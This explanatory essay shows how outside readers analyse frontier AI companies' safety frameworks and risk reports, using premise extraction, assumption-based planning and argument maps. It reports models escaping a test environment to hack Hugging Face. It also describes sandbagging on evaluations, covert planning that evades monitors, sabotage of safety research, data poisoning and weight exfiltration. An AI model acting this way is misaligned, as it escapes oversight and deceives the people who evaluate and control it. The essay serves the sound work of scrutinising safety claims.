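# How outside readers map and test the arguments in AI developers' safety documents

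## AI developers' safety documents and their outside readers

Companies that train the most capable AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, publish documents about the severe harm those models might do and the steps they take to prevent it. They worry most about help with biological weapons, automated cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. In these documents the companies state or imply reassuring claims, for example that they will notice a dangerous ability in time or that a model now on sale poses little risk. Nonprofit groups, evaluators, academics and bloggers read the documents to work out what these claims depend on and which parts of that support are weak. Their methods come largely from older fields such as logic and safety engineering.

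### What the documents assert

A safety framework is a company's policy for identifying, measuring and limiting severe risks from its models. OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework, Anthropic calls its the Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind calls its the Frontier Safety Framework. These documents typically make conditional promises that if a model has a given capability, the company will put a given protection in place before releasing it. A company can keep such a promise without its readers learning anything about whether its current models are dangerous.

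In a risk report, a company claims that the risk from particular models is at a stated level at a particular time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in February 2026, commits the company to publishing a risk report every three to six months. Each report must cover the specific ways a model might cause catastrophe, the evidence on what current models can do, the protections in place, and the risk that remains despite them. Anthropic must also explain why it thinks the benefits justify that remaining risk. Engineers call the strictest form of such an argument a safety case, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

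Strategy papers are looser documents in which a company explains how it expects the development of much more powerful AI to go well, given its rivals, the governments involved and the research still undone. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap partly resembles one. It sets goals for security and for alignment (getting models to pursue what their makers intend), which Anthropic describes as public targets it will grade itself on, not hard commitments. One document can also mix the types. Anthropic's rewritten 2026 policy is a framework, but in its introduction Anthropic argues that a pause by one careful developer could leave the world less safe, which is a forecast about competitors.

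### One rule in everyday words

Most companies build their frameworks from rules that pair a capability threshold with safeguards. The threshold is a level of model ability at which the company must strengthen its protections, and the safeguards are the measures meant to keep that ability from causing harm. OpenAI's rule on biological and chemical weapons is a typical example. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares it with other companies' rules in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

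A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold once it can give a "novice", meaning anyone with basic relevant training, meaningful help towards making a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI measures that help against what the same person could do with the tools of 2021. If the baseline were instead the latest chatbots, each new model would add only a little, and perhaps none would ever reach the threshold.

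When OpenAI trains a new model, its staff test it to find the most it can do. If they judge that it falls short of the High threshold, this rule requires nothing more. If they judge that it has reached High, OpenAI must apply suitable security controls while development continues, and may not release the model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk of severe harm. The level above High, "Critical", is for a model that could, for instance, enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent. At that level, OpenAI requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

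The rule depends on two judgements by people inside the company, one about the model's ability and one about whether the safeguards are enough, and neither is tied to a number. The labels also can't be compared directly between companies. Microsoft defines its "High" level partly as meaningful help for a "medium-skilled" person, such as someone with a science or engineering education. OpenAI may call much the same person a novice.

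### Premises and conclusions

The conclusion of an argument is the statement that the argument is there to establish. A premise is a statement from which, together with others, the conclusion follows. The conclusion that a reassured reader might take from OpenAI's rule is that no model the company releases will give a novice serious help with a biological weapon. To get there, the reader needs at least these premises:

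1. OpenAI does not release a model that has reached High until it judges the safeguards sufficient.
2. When a model has reached High, OpenAI's testers find out.
3. Safeguards that OpenAI judges sufficient really do stop a novice who tries to get round them.

OpenAI commits itself to the first premise. It comes close to the second, but it wrote only that its testing efforts are "designed to detect" the threshold levels, and such testing could still miss them. The conclusion also depends on the third premise, that the company's judgements of sufficiency are correct, which the document does not state.

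If any one of the three fails, the conclusion loses its support, although it might still be true. OpenAI also writes that an internal Safety Advisory Group approves the accounts of possible harm behind each threshold. The conclusion does not depend on which committee does this, because another competent one could do the same job.

Gaps like the third premise are common. In *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) compared five companies' frameworks with international standards for risk management. They found that companies often leave implicit what they mean by "risk", why they set their thresholds where they did, and how a test result translates into the likelihood and severity of harm.

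### How frameworks spread

METR introduced the idea of a responsible scaling policy in 2023, and Anthropic published the first version of its own that September. In May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which committed them to publishing similar protocols. Four more companies have joined since. By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with a published framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

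All twelve texts describe safeguards for release, but only nine set capability thresholds and only eight state conditions under which the company would halt development. Companies also keep revising their frameworks, so a reader's findings apply only to the version examined. Anthropic's changelog, for example, lists five versions between September 2023 and February 2026.

### Why the wording now matters in law

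Safety frameworks began as voluntary documents, but in September 2025 California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually cited as SB 53. Under Business and Professions Code section 22757.12, a large developer of frontier models (the most advanced ones) must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. Violations, which include a company's failure to comply with its own framework, carry a civil penalty of up to $1 million each, according to an analysis of the bill by the California Legislature.

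California prescribes no thresholds, so each company writes the rule that it can later be fined for breaking, which gives it a reason to write loosely. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a study from the nonprofit SaferAI, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for steps as large as a pause in development. Much of that wording predates SB 53, so the law is unlikely to have caused it, but it does affect enforcement. The study notes that what would count as a violation remains legally unclear. According to a committee analysis for the California Assembly, lawmakers also dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030, which could have served as a check, and raised the revenue cutoff for a "large" developer from $100 million to $500 million.

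In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had got out of their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. SB 53, California's AI safety law, did not cover the incident, as Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. By late August OpenAI, which had opposed the law, was asking California to strengthen it, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. That autumn California also enacted a scheme for AI audits and independent verification organisations, the third such state scheme according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

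New York and Illinois now have frontier AI laws built, like California's, around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the think tank report *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026). It is less certain whether such state laws will last. A draft federal bill would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (GovTech, 2026). The fight over federal override was apparently still going on in late November, based on *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026).

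The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models. A provider can show that it meets them by signing a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Signatories to the safety chapter must give a safety framework to the AI Office, which enforces the rules for these models within the Commission. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not listed.

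The Code specifies the contents of a framework in more detail than SB 53 does. Signatories must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. They must also describe who holds each of four responsibilities (risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance). The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is mostly about how to interpret this requirement. A signatory that leaves out who is responsible for a risk therefore has a compliance problem as well as a gap in its argument.

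The European Commission's powers to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models took effect on schedule on 2 August 2026, as Gao (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* for the Chinese outlet Yicai. An amending law had postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 at the earliest. The Commission can fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. On 24 August the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler (2026), in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, read them as a sign that the cooperative grace period was over.

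### Who reads, and what they can see

Raters such as SaferAI, the Future of Life Institute (in its AI Safety Index) and the website AI Lab Watch score companies against fixed criteria. SaferAI's team scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, based on what the companies had put in writing. Stelling and colleagues list as one of the study's limits that documented commitments may not match actual practice.

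Evaluators with company access see more than the public does. METR, for example, has used nonpublic material to review Anthropic's published risk arguments. Under Anthropic's policy, an outside reviewer receives the risk report with only the redactions needed to comply with the law or protect the company's legal rights, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. Reviewers must keep confidential details private but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about Anthropic. However, Anthropic chooses the reviewers, and it commits to a full review only when a report covers models above a high capability threshold and the public version is "significantly redacted". Anthropic defines this to mean that someone with only the public version "could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with our conclusions".

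Such access is also uneven. Martino Lena's opinion piece *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (2026) points out that Anthropic gave the UK's AI Security Institute no early access to Mythos 5.1, and that a few days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators. Regulators can compel disclosure, but only once they know what to ask for. Gao reports that after the Hugging Face break-in, Brando Benifei, a leading member of the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post.

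Academics and commentators mostly have only the public text, but it gives them plenty to examine. Martino Lena takes an example from the system card (the document of test results that accompanies a new model) for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. When a model refuses a dangerous request during a test of its abilities, testers cannot tell whether it is unable to help or merely unwilling. OpenAI counted refusals as successes, as if the model could have done the task. This errs towards overstating danger, which Lena finds defensible, but she objects that OpenAI presented a choice about which mistake to prefer as if it were part of the technical method.

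In the same card, she notes, OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, but it released the model anyway, treating the model's alignment as the main safeguard. A careful outsider can learn from the card that the case for release depends heavily on alignment, but not whether Astra is in fact aligned. A document may also make a company's plan look worse than it is, for instance because the company keeps its security arrangements private. It is therefore unclear how much readers can learn from a text about the soundness of the plan behind it.

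## Turning a company policy into a list of premises

Most of a company's safety framework consists of promises, which can't serve as premises because they are neither true nor false. To judge the framework as an argument, readers have to choose a conclusion, rewrite the promises as predictions, and add any other premises needed for the conclusion to follow.

### A worked conversion

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is convenient to practise on because Google sets out in one place when it will accept the risk from a model. Its main thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, are the lowest levels of ability at which a model without protections could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google assesses each new frontier model against them before its first release outside the company, with an exception for some low-risk trials.

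If a model has reached no capability level, Google deems its risk acceptable, reasoning that it "should not possess the capabilities" a severe scenario would require. If a model has reached a level for misuse, Google sets two conditions. For release outside the company, it must judge that measures such as safety training and monitoring have made the remaining risk acceptable. It must also protect the model's weights (the learned numbers a thief would need to run a copy) to a recommended standard, or judge that its security is adequate anyway.

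The first step is to state the policy's conclusion, which should be that catastrophic risk stays acceptable. That is what a worried reader wants to know, and it could be false however carefully Google followed its procedure. "Google deems the risk acceptable" is not a suitable conclusion because Google makes it true by deciding it.

Next, the reader restates the company's promises as premises. Google's commitment to assess new models becomes "Google will have tested every new frontier model before general release". Its conditions on misuse become "Google will not release a model that has reached a level unless it judges the safeguards adequate".

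The reader then imagines a world in which Google does all of this and a catastrophe happens anyway. Perhaps a model proves dangerous in some field that nobody tested, or a rival releases an equally capable model with no protections. Whatever would have ruled the story out is a missing premise. For a rule like Google's, six premises deal with most of the stories:

1. **The tracked domains cover the dangers.** Google tracks four areas (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and AI research together with misalignment), which it chose on the basis of "early research".
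2. **The tests detect the ability in time.** Google sets "alert thresholds" meant to warn it if a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment.
3. **The safeguards suffice.** Google judges this itself, and admits that its assessments will often be partly subjective.
4. **The safeguards are ready when needed.** Google may choose the specific measures only once a model has reached the level.
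5. **The company acts when acting is costly.** Google writes that its measures should balance safety with innovation, which leaves open what it would do when safety is expensive.
6. **Other developers do not undo the result.** Google acknowledges this one outright: some of its measures protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection.

Writing the argument out like this also shows that the word "acceptable" appears in both the condition and the conclusion. Google accepts a model if the safeguards have brought its risk to an acceptable level, and the rule sets no number for that level. Instead, Google lists considerations, including the protections on other companies' models. It reasons that if similarly capable models are already public with few safeguards, releasing its own probably adds little risk. That may well be right, but the total risk could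 still be unacceptable, because several companies could each add a little to a level that was already too high.

The conclusion is also broader than the rule. For misuse, Google requires the deployment safeguards only when it releases a model externally. For AI research and misalignment, it also requires them for high-risk use inside the company, but not for further development. To reach a conclusion about catastrophic risk in general, a reader has to add the premise that models do no great damage before release. That premise is hard to take for granted after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face from a test environment.

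### Assumptions the argument needs and assumptions the author used

The reader supplied several of these premises, and Google's staff may never have thought of them in that form. In 1982 the philosopher Robert Ennis distinguished needed assumptions, which an argument requires to work, from used assumptions, which the author relied on in making the argument.

Ennis also distinguished three roles that an unstated assumption can play, according to *The Problem of Missing Premisses*. A back-up supports a stated premise, as the assumption that Google searched broadly for risks supports its choice of four domains. A presupposition must be true for a stated premise to make sense. For example, saying that a model "reaches" a capability level presupposes that abilities come in levels that a tester could tell apart. A gap-filler, such as the premise that the safeguards suffice, makes the conclusion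 follow from the stated premises. The question of whether an assumption is needed or used arises for gap-fillers in particular.

A reader can establish that an argument needs an assumption by showing that the conclusion doesn't follow without it, though more than one premise can often fill the same gap. To show that the author used that assumption, the reader has to argue that it best explains why the author wrote what they wrote, and another explanation may be better. Helgesson likewise argues that critical readers have to consider the author's intentions when they identify implicit assumptions in a text.

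Google's framework contains clear examples of both. Google plans to test more often, or move its alert thresholds, if fast progress makes its "safety buffer" inadequate, which is good evidence that it relies on having a buffer. The conclusion about society also depends on other developers being careful. Google acknowledges this but never asserts that they will be. A critic could fairly write that Google's plan protects society only if its rivals are careful, but not that Google believes they are.

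### Which assumptions matter most

A plan can contain hundreds of assumptions, most of them harmless. RAND, an American research institute, developed a method for sorting them while helping the US Army plan its doctrine up to 30 years ahead. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) applies two tests. An assumption is important if negating it would significantly change the plan, and vulnerable if a plausible event could make it fail within the period the plan covers.

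The test for importance gives some unexpected results. The Army had spent a great deal of energy and money preparing to fight alongside other nations' forces. RAND still classed the assumption that it would do so as unimportant, because the Army would have operated in much the same way without allies. RAND classed the assumption that the Army's long-range weapons would be effective as important, because the doctrine depended on them.

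Dewar's 2002 book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, renamed the important assumptions "load-bearing" and illustrated them with a plan for dinner at a restaurant. The assumption that the guest is free on Friday is always load-bearing, because the dinner depends on it. It may also be very vulnerable on a first date, but it is fairly safe for a spouse's birthday. The assumptions to worry about are both load-bearing and vulnerable.

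RAND's researchers found 23 assumptions behind the Army's proposed doctrine, eight of them unstated. To find assumptions, they recommend looking for sentences that express a choice. "We will stress offensive operations" suggests that the planners believe something about the world that makes attack the better option. A promise to produce the best soldiers reveals very little, since no army would aim for the opposite. To argue that a plan rests on an unstated assumption, they would show where the plan relies on it and that the planners never discussed what to do if it failed. The same advice works on safety frameworks, where sentences about "robust" safeguards are common but sentences that rule something out are more informative.

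To find vulnerabilities, the researchers asked 16 RAND staff and Army officers to imagine that they had slept for 30 years. Each had to work out the Army's new role but could first ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world. One asked, in effect, whether breakthroughs had made long-range weapons ineffective. The questions gave RAND a list of changes that informed people found plausible, to compare with the Army's assumptions. Dewar and colleagues thought that outsiders might even do this step better than members of the organisation, which is somewhat encouraging for people who read AI companies' plans from outside.

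The tests give different results for the six premises of Google's rule. If the safeguards are not ready in time, the rule would hold back a model that Google had not yet released, so the premise that they will be ready matters most for models already on sale or in use inside the company. If the model evaluations miss the ability, the rule never comes into play, because Google would class the model as having reached no level and accept its risk.

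### Signposts, and a case where one appeared

RAND's planners also choose signposts, which are events or thresholds that clearly indicate a change in how vulnerable an assumption is. Shell once considered building an expensive gas platform in the North Atlantic, on the assumption that gas prices would hold. European countries had informally agreed to limit Soviet gas and oil to 35% of their markets. Shell's planners worked out that a political thaw could end the agreement and named Mikhail Gorbachev among the people who might lead one, so his rise to power in 1985 was a signpost.

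Good signposts are unambiguous and hard to fake. Capability thresholds are a kind of signpost for the assumption that a model is too weak to do severe harm, but a model might fake the result by deliberately underperforming on tests, which developers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists sandbagging as an area for research and proposes either tests that overcome it or a cautious upper estimate of what the model can do.

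That framework also contains an assumption that events later tested. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it had no models at its "Critical" level, and that it expected to update the framework before any model got there. This assumption mattered because OpenAI had not yet specified what safeguards would be good enough for a Critical model, and its rule was to "halt further development" until it had.

The obvious signpost, a test result close to Critical, came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in the then-unreleased Astra. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was still rewriting the framework on 18 August. Two weeks later, OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra* and cited the existing framework, so the expected update apparently did not arrive in time.

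The halt rule was what RAND calls a hedging action, a step that prepares an organisation for the failure of an assumption. OpenAI acted at least partly in the spirit of the rule. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company paused some training and put its largest run on hold, and puts the computing overhead of its new monitoring at about 20%. This is evidence that a company will act even when doing so delays training and uses more computing power, but it is only one case, and OpenAI was under unusual scrutiny at the time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives the Hugging Face incident as one of two developments behind the changes.

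Nobody has shown by experiment that RAND's method prevents surprises. Dewar and colleagues concede that nothing done in the short term can prove a planning method, and they cite its adoption by Army planners as the main sign that it works. Dewar's best anecdote is about a manufacturer whose plans appeared to assume that the economic boom would last. RAND pointed this out in late 2000, and the market turned before the company had fully considered a downturn.

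### The assumptions behind the tests

The premise that tests detect a dangerous ability in time combines several smaller premises, which *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) separates. Barnett and Thiergart both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI. They explain that evaluators normally think of ways a model could cause harm, design safer "proxy" tasks that call for similar abilities, and try to get the model to do those instead of the dangerous act itself. If the model can't do them, the evaluators infer that it is probably not dangerous.

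For models that don't exist yet, evaluators look for precursors, abilities they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. This works only if the precursors appear early enough to give a useful warning. The paper lists three assumptions behind tests of existing models and seven behind forecasts about future ones, and discusses how far evaluators could justify each.

| Assumption | What has to be true | Can evaluators justify it? |
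|---|---|---|
| **Existing models** | | |
| Complete threat modelling | Evaluators have thought of every route to harm | Perhaps for misuse by people; much harder for AI acting on its own |
| Valid proxy tasks | A model that fails the proxy would fail the dangerous task | Perhaps for misuse; unclear for AI acting on its own |
| Adequate elicitation | Evaluators bring out the model's full ability | Perhaps for misuse, if evaluators have better access than users; unclear for AI acting on its own |
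| **Future models** | | |
| Complete coverage of future threats | Evaluators have thought of every route open to the next models | Not yet for misuse; not feasible for AI acting on its own |
| Valid proxies for precursors | The proxy tasks measure the warning abilities | Much as for existing models |
| Necessary precursors | The dangerous ability can't appear without the warning ability | Not rigorously at present |
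| Adequate elicitation of precursors | Evaluators bring out the warning abilities in full | Much as for existing models |
| A sufficient compute gap | Enough extra training computation separates warning from danger | Not robustly |
| Complete tracking of inputs | Evaluators know every factor that is making models more capable | Possibly, if developers report honestly |
| Accurate forecasts | Evaluators can predict ability from those factors | No track record yet |

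Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish such a list and defend each item, with outside experts reviewing the defence. They argue that development should stop if a developer can't justify the assumptions behind a high-risk system, just as it should if tests reveal danger. They still favour testing even where the assumptions are weak, but they don't want developers to cite the results as proof of safety.

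The proposal's weak point is its standard of proof. According to the paper, evaluators can't now justify several of the assumptions, so a strict regulator would have to halt the most advanced work almost immediately. A developer could reply that several imperfect sources of evidence may together justify moderate confidence, and that policy has to rely on that. The paper contains no measurements that would settle how unreliable the assumptions are. If the proposal is treated only as a request for disclosure, it asks for much less, and developers have begun to meet parts of it.

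OpenAI, for instance, writes that it tests versions of its models that almost never refuse on safety grounds, using the best available supporting software. It also treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. Both practices bear on whether evaluators bring out a model's full ability. Google accepts that in most areas outsiders may try harder than its own testers to draw out dangerous abilities, so it tests conservatively. For AI research, it may rely partly on how much AI is speeding up its own work, because it does not expect any other group to put in significantly more effort than it does. Outsiders can dispute this assumption because Google states it.

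### A developer that states its assumptions

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper on how to make very capable AI safe, goes further and sets out its core assumptions, the evidence for them, and their consequences for the plan. One assumption is that AI ability has no "human ceiling", meaning that AI need not stop improving once it matches people. The paper supports this with three claims, the first of which is that AI has already clearly outperformed humans on several well-defined tasks.

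Safety methods must therefore draw on new AI abilities as they arrive. The researchers expect that AI will eventually have to do the "vast majority" of the thinking in safety work, and that people will have to make decisions in a short time by human standards.

Because the researchers state the assumption, critics don't have to guess whether they used it and can go straight to its consequences. If AI stalled at human level, the researchers would presumably want a different plan, so RAND would class the assumption as important. But a stall would hardly weaken the case for safety, since weaker systems should be easier to control. A more worrying premise follows from the plan itself. If AI does most of the safety work, either that work must be trustworthy or people must be able to check it quickly. The researchers recognise this and stress that humans need to verify the results of AI-run safety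 research efficiently, but whether people will be able to do so remains uncertain.

### What a policy's wording lets people do

The methods so far identify what must be true for a framework to work. Affordance analysis instead examines what the text makes its readers do or leaves them free to do, so it is most relevant to the premise that the company will act even when doing so hurts its own interests. The term comes from psychology, where an affordance is, roughly, what an object makes possible for a particular person. A football makes a game possible, but only for people who can find it, know how to play and live among others who want to play.

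*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of the theory with six labels for how an object affects an action. "Demand" and "refuse" are the strongest, because nobody can work around them. "Request", "encourage" and "discourage" are weaker, and "allow" is neutral. A complete analysis also covers whether people notice the opportunity, have the skill to take it, and have the standing to do so.

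The team first compared the risks that OpenAI tracks with the 24 categories in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks from the research literature. They then took passages from the framework and labelled what each did for one of three decision-makers: OpenAI's leadership (the chief executive or a person he designates), the internal Safety Advisory Group, and the board's Safety and Security Committee.

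| What OpenAI wrote | Decision-maker | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership appoints the advisory group's members | Leadership | Requests that leadership alone decide who evaluates risks |
| Leadership can decide without the advisory group | Leadership | Allows leadership to bypass evaluations |
| The same passage | Advisory group | Refuses the group any power to block |
| OpenAI is dropping the levels "low" and "medium" | Leadership | Encourages release of "medium" models without extra safeguards |
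| The board may reverse a decision | Board committee | Requests that the committee step in when necessary |

Coggins and colleagues found that OpenAI requests evaluation of only a small minority of AI risks and does not require evaluation of any. They also found that it encourages the release of models with "medium" ability to cause severe harm and allows its chief executive to release more dangerous ones, especially if competitors have done so. They concluded that the framework does not guarantee any risk mitigation.

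The finding that OpenAI demands nothing is the most striking and the least secure. OpenAI wrote that systems reaching its High level "must have" adequate safeguards before release. Coggins and colleagues do not count such wording as a demand, partly because the framework is "nothing more than a PDF file". By that standard, no company's policy could demand anything, however strict its language, so the finding can't be used to distinguish a strong framework from a weak one. SaferAI's raters, by contrast, give companies different scores for how much discretion their wording leaves.

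The evidence for "encourages" is also weak. OpenAI said it dropped "low" and "medium" because those levels played no practical part in its work. Leaving out medium-level models looks more like allowing their release than encouraging it.

The coverage finding partly reflects the framework's scope. Coggins and colleagues count 21 of the 24 risk categories as deprioritised, but many of these, such as unfair discrimination or environmental harm, fall outside a framework that OpenAI limits to thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They also note that OpenAI tests for bias, hallucination and other problems elsewhere. Their better objection is to how OpenAI chooses which risks to track. For example, a risk must be measurable, and its harm must be immediate or irreversible. Severe harm can lack these properties, so the criteria could exclude a real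 danger, although OpenAI keeps a separate list of harder-to-measure risks for research.

The analysis of the chief executive's power is stronger. OpenAI states plainly that leadership may reject the advisory group's recommendations and that the group can't "filibuster". But the paper is wrong to add that the chief executive, Sam Altman, co-led the board committee meant to oversee him. It relies on OpenAI's 2024 announcement of the committee, and Altman left the committee that September. OpenAI may relax its safeguards in response to another developer only if it judges that overall risk won't meaningfully rise, announces the change, and stays more protective than the other company.

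Coggins and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one framework and did not systematically examine its legal context. That context matters more now, because California fines companies for breaking their own frameworks. The threat of a fine gives a word like "must" some of the force that they found missing. It does less to limit the chief executive's discretion, because OpenAI wrote that discretion into the framework. A chief executive who overrode the advisory group could argue that he was following the framework.

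## Argument maps of safety documents

An argument map is a diagram of how the statements in an argument relate. Each statement gets a box, and lines show which statements are reasons for or against which others. A list of premises, like the six behind Google's rule, leaves out these relations. Some premises may give no support without the others, and one may be the main reason for believing three of the rest.

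### The parts of a map

Suppose a developer argues that its model can't help a novice make a biological weapon. That is the main claim, and the developer offers three reasons to believe it:

- **A.** The model failed a set of proxy tasks.
- **B.** A model able to help a novice would have passed those tasks.
- **C.** Ten biologists spent a week with the model and got nothing from it that they couldn't find in a textbook.

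A and B support the claim only together. If B is false, failing the tasks shows nothing about the danger, and if A is false, B has nothing to apply to. Mappers call A and B linked premises, join them with a bracket and draw one line from the bracket to the claim. C is an independent premise and gets its own line, because it would still be some evidence if the proxy tasks were useless. To tell whether two premises are linked or independent, a reader can suppose that one is false and ask whether the other still gives any reason to believe the claim.

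If a critic refutes B, A therefore no longer supports the claim either, but the critic still has to answer C. If the developer had offered only A and B, refuting either would leave the claim unsupported.

An attack is a reason against a part of the map. "The testers graded two tasks wrongly" attacks premise A, and "a capable model might fail on purpose" attacks premise B. "The developer trained the model further after the tests" attacks the step from the premises to the claim. Both premises are still true, but the model on sale is no longer the one that failed.

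### Summaries, flowcharts and fault trees

A mapper keeps every point the conclusion depends on, even one that takes up half a page near the end, and can drop fifty pages of description that don't support the conclusion, whereas a summary keeps the points that take up the most space, usually in the same order.

An arrow in an argument map means that one claim is a reason to believe another, whereas an arrow in a flowchart points to the next step. Google's framework converts easily into a flowchart in which staff test the model, check whether it has reached a capability level, and if so judge the safeguards. Staff could follow this chart perfectly without anyone learning why the procedure keeps people safe.

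Fault trees are the method most similar to argument maps. Engineers start with an accident and work backwards through the events that could cause it, joining them with AND gates (every event must happen) and OR gates (any one is enough). They may also attach a probability to each event. A fault tree doesn't include the reasons for believing that it is complete, whereas an argument map can include "we have found every route to the accident" as a premise that critics can challenge.

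### Three notations

The best-known scheme for laying out an argument comes from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's *The Uses of Argument* (1958). Safety engineers later developed notations for much larger arguments. Claims-arguments-evidence (CAE) came from the British consultancy Adelard, and goal structuring notation (GSN) from the University of York. The notations differ partly in where they put premise B from the example above, which links failing the tests to lacking the ability.

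| Notation | Main parts | Where premise B goes |
|---|---|---|
| Toulmin's scheme | Data, claim, warrant, backing, qualifier, rebuttal | In the warrant, the general rule that takes a reader from data to claim |
| CAE | Claims, arguments, evidence | In an argument box between the evidence and the claim |
| GSN | Goals, strategies, solutions, with context, assumptions and justifications | In the strategy, or in an assumption attached to it |

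Toulmin's scheme records doubt with a qualifier, a word such as "probably", and a rebuttal, which states the conditions under which the claim would not hold. The scheme suits a single step of an argument and gets clumsy beyond a few. CAE and GSN maps can grow to hundreds of boxes, since whatever supports one claim can itself become a claim with support below it, but engineers had to add standard symbols for counter-arguments later. The choice of notation matters fairly little for reading a company's document. Indented text is enough if the reader marks which premises are linked.

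### Anthropic's August 2026 argument

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is a good document to map because Anthropic numbered its claims. One section concerns "misalignment in high-stakes settings", in which a model with real power inside an organisation uses it to tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions, making a catastrophe more likely. Anthropic lists eight pathways, including a model quietly underperforming on safety research, planting flaws in code, poisoning the training data of later models, and copying its own weights to outside computers. The section mainly covers Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable internal model called Model 2.

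Anthropic rated this risk "low", up from "very low", and cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026).

The argument depends on a few definitions. Misalignment is "known" if Anthropic has reason to think it exists. It is "pervasive" if it occurs over a wide range of inputs, so that training or testing should reveal it, and "context-dependent" if it occurs only under conditions narrow enough for testers to miss. It is "severe" if it could contribute to one of the eight pathways. "Covert capabilities" are a model's abilities to deliberately undermine the oversight that Anthropic relies on, for example by planning without leaving a trace in its written reasoning.

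With the wording shortened, the map looks like this:

```
CONCLUSION: Risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings is low
|
|-- Little harm comes through the eight listed pathways
|   |
|   |-- from known misalignment
|   |      Claim 2: expected harm is low
|   |      Claim 5: safeguards would probably stop the harm
|   |
|   |-- from unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment
|   |      Claim 3: it very probably does not exist
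|   |      Claim 6: safeguards are somewhat likely to stop the harm
|   |
|   |-- from unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment
|          Claim 4: expected harm is low
|          Claim 5: safeguards would probably stop the harm
|
|-- Claim 7: the threat modelling is sufficient
|            (so little harm comes by other routes)
|
|-- Claim 8: risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low

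Claim 1: models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities
   supports Claims 2, 3, 4 and 5, and bears on Claim 6
```

Anthropic treats the total risk as a sum, so the three main branches are linked premises. If any one branch contributed a lot of harm, the total would be high even if the others were small. The same is true of the three kinds of misalignment under the first branch.

For each kind of misalignment, Anthropic multiplies the probability that the misalignment exists, the harm expected if it does, and the fraction of that harm that safeguards would fail to stop. The product is small if any one factor is small enough, so the paired claims are roughly independent premises. Even if Claim 2 is wrong and the misbehaviour Anthropic has already seen is more dangerous than it thinks, the harm could still be low if Claim 5 holds.

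That looks like a sturdy design, with a backup for each kind of misalignment. The trouble is Claim 1, because Anthropic uses it on both sides of the pairs:

- For Claim 2, Anthropic argues that the misbehaviour it has seen came from models trying too hard to finish a task, and that it has seen no sign of hidden aims.
- For Claim 3, it argues partly that earlier models, trained in similar ways, never showed severe pervasive misalignment. It assumes that it would have noticed.
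- Claim 4 has much the same support as Claim 3, with less confidence.
- For most of Claim 5, it argues that a misaligned model would make many attempts, that some would fall where Anthropic monitors, that the monitors would catch at least one, and that staff would then fix the problem.

In each case, Anthropic reasons from not having seen something, or from expecting to see it. That is good evidence only if the models can't hide what Anthropic is looking for. If they can, the backup may fail along with the claim it backs up.

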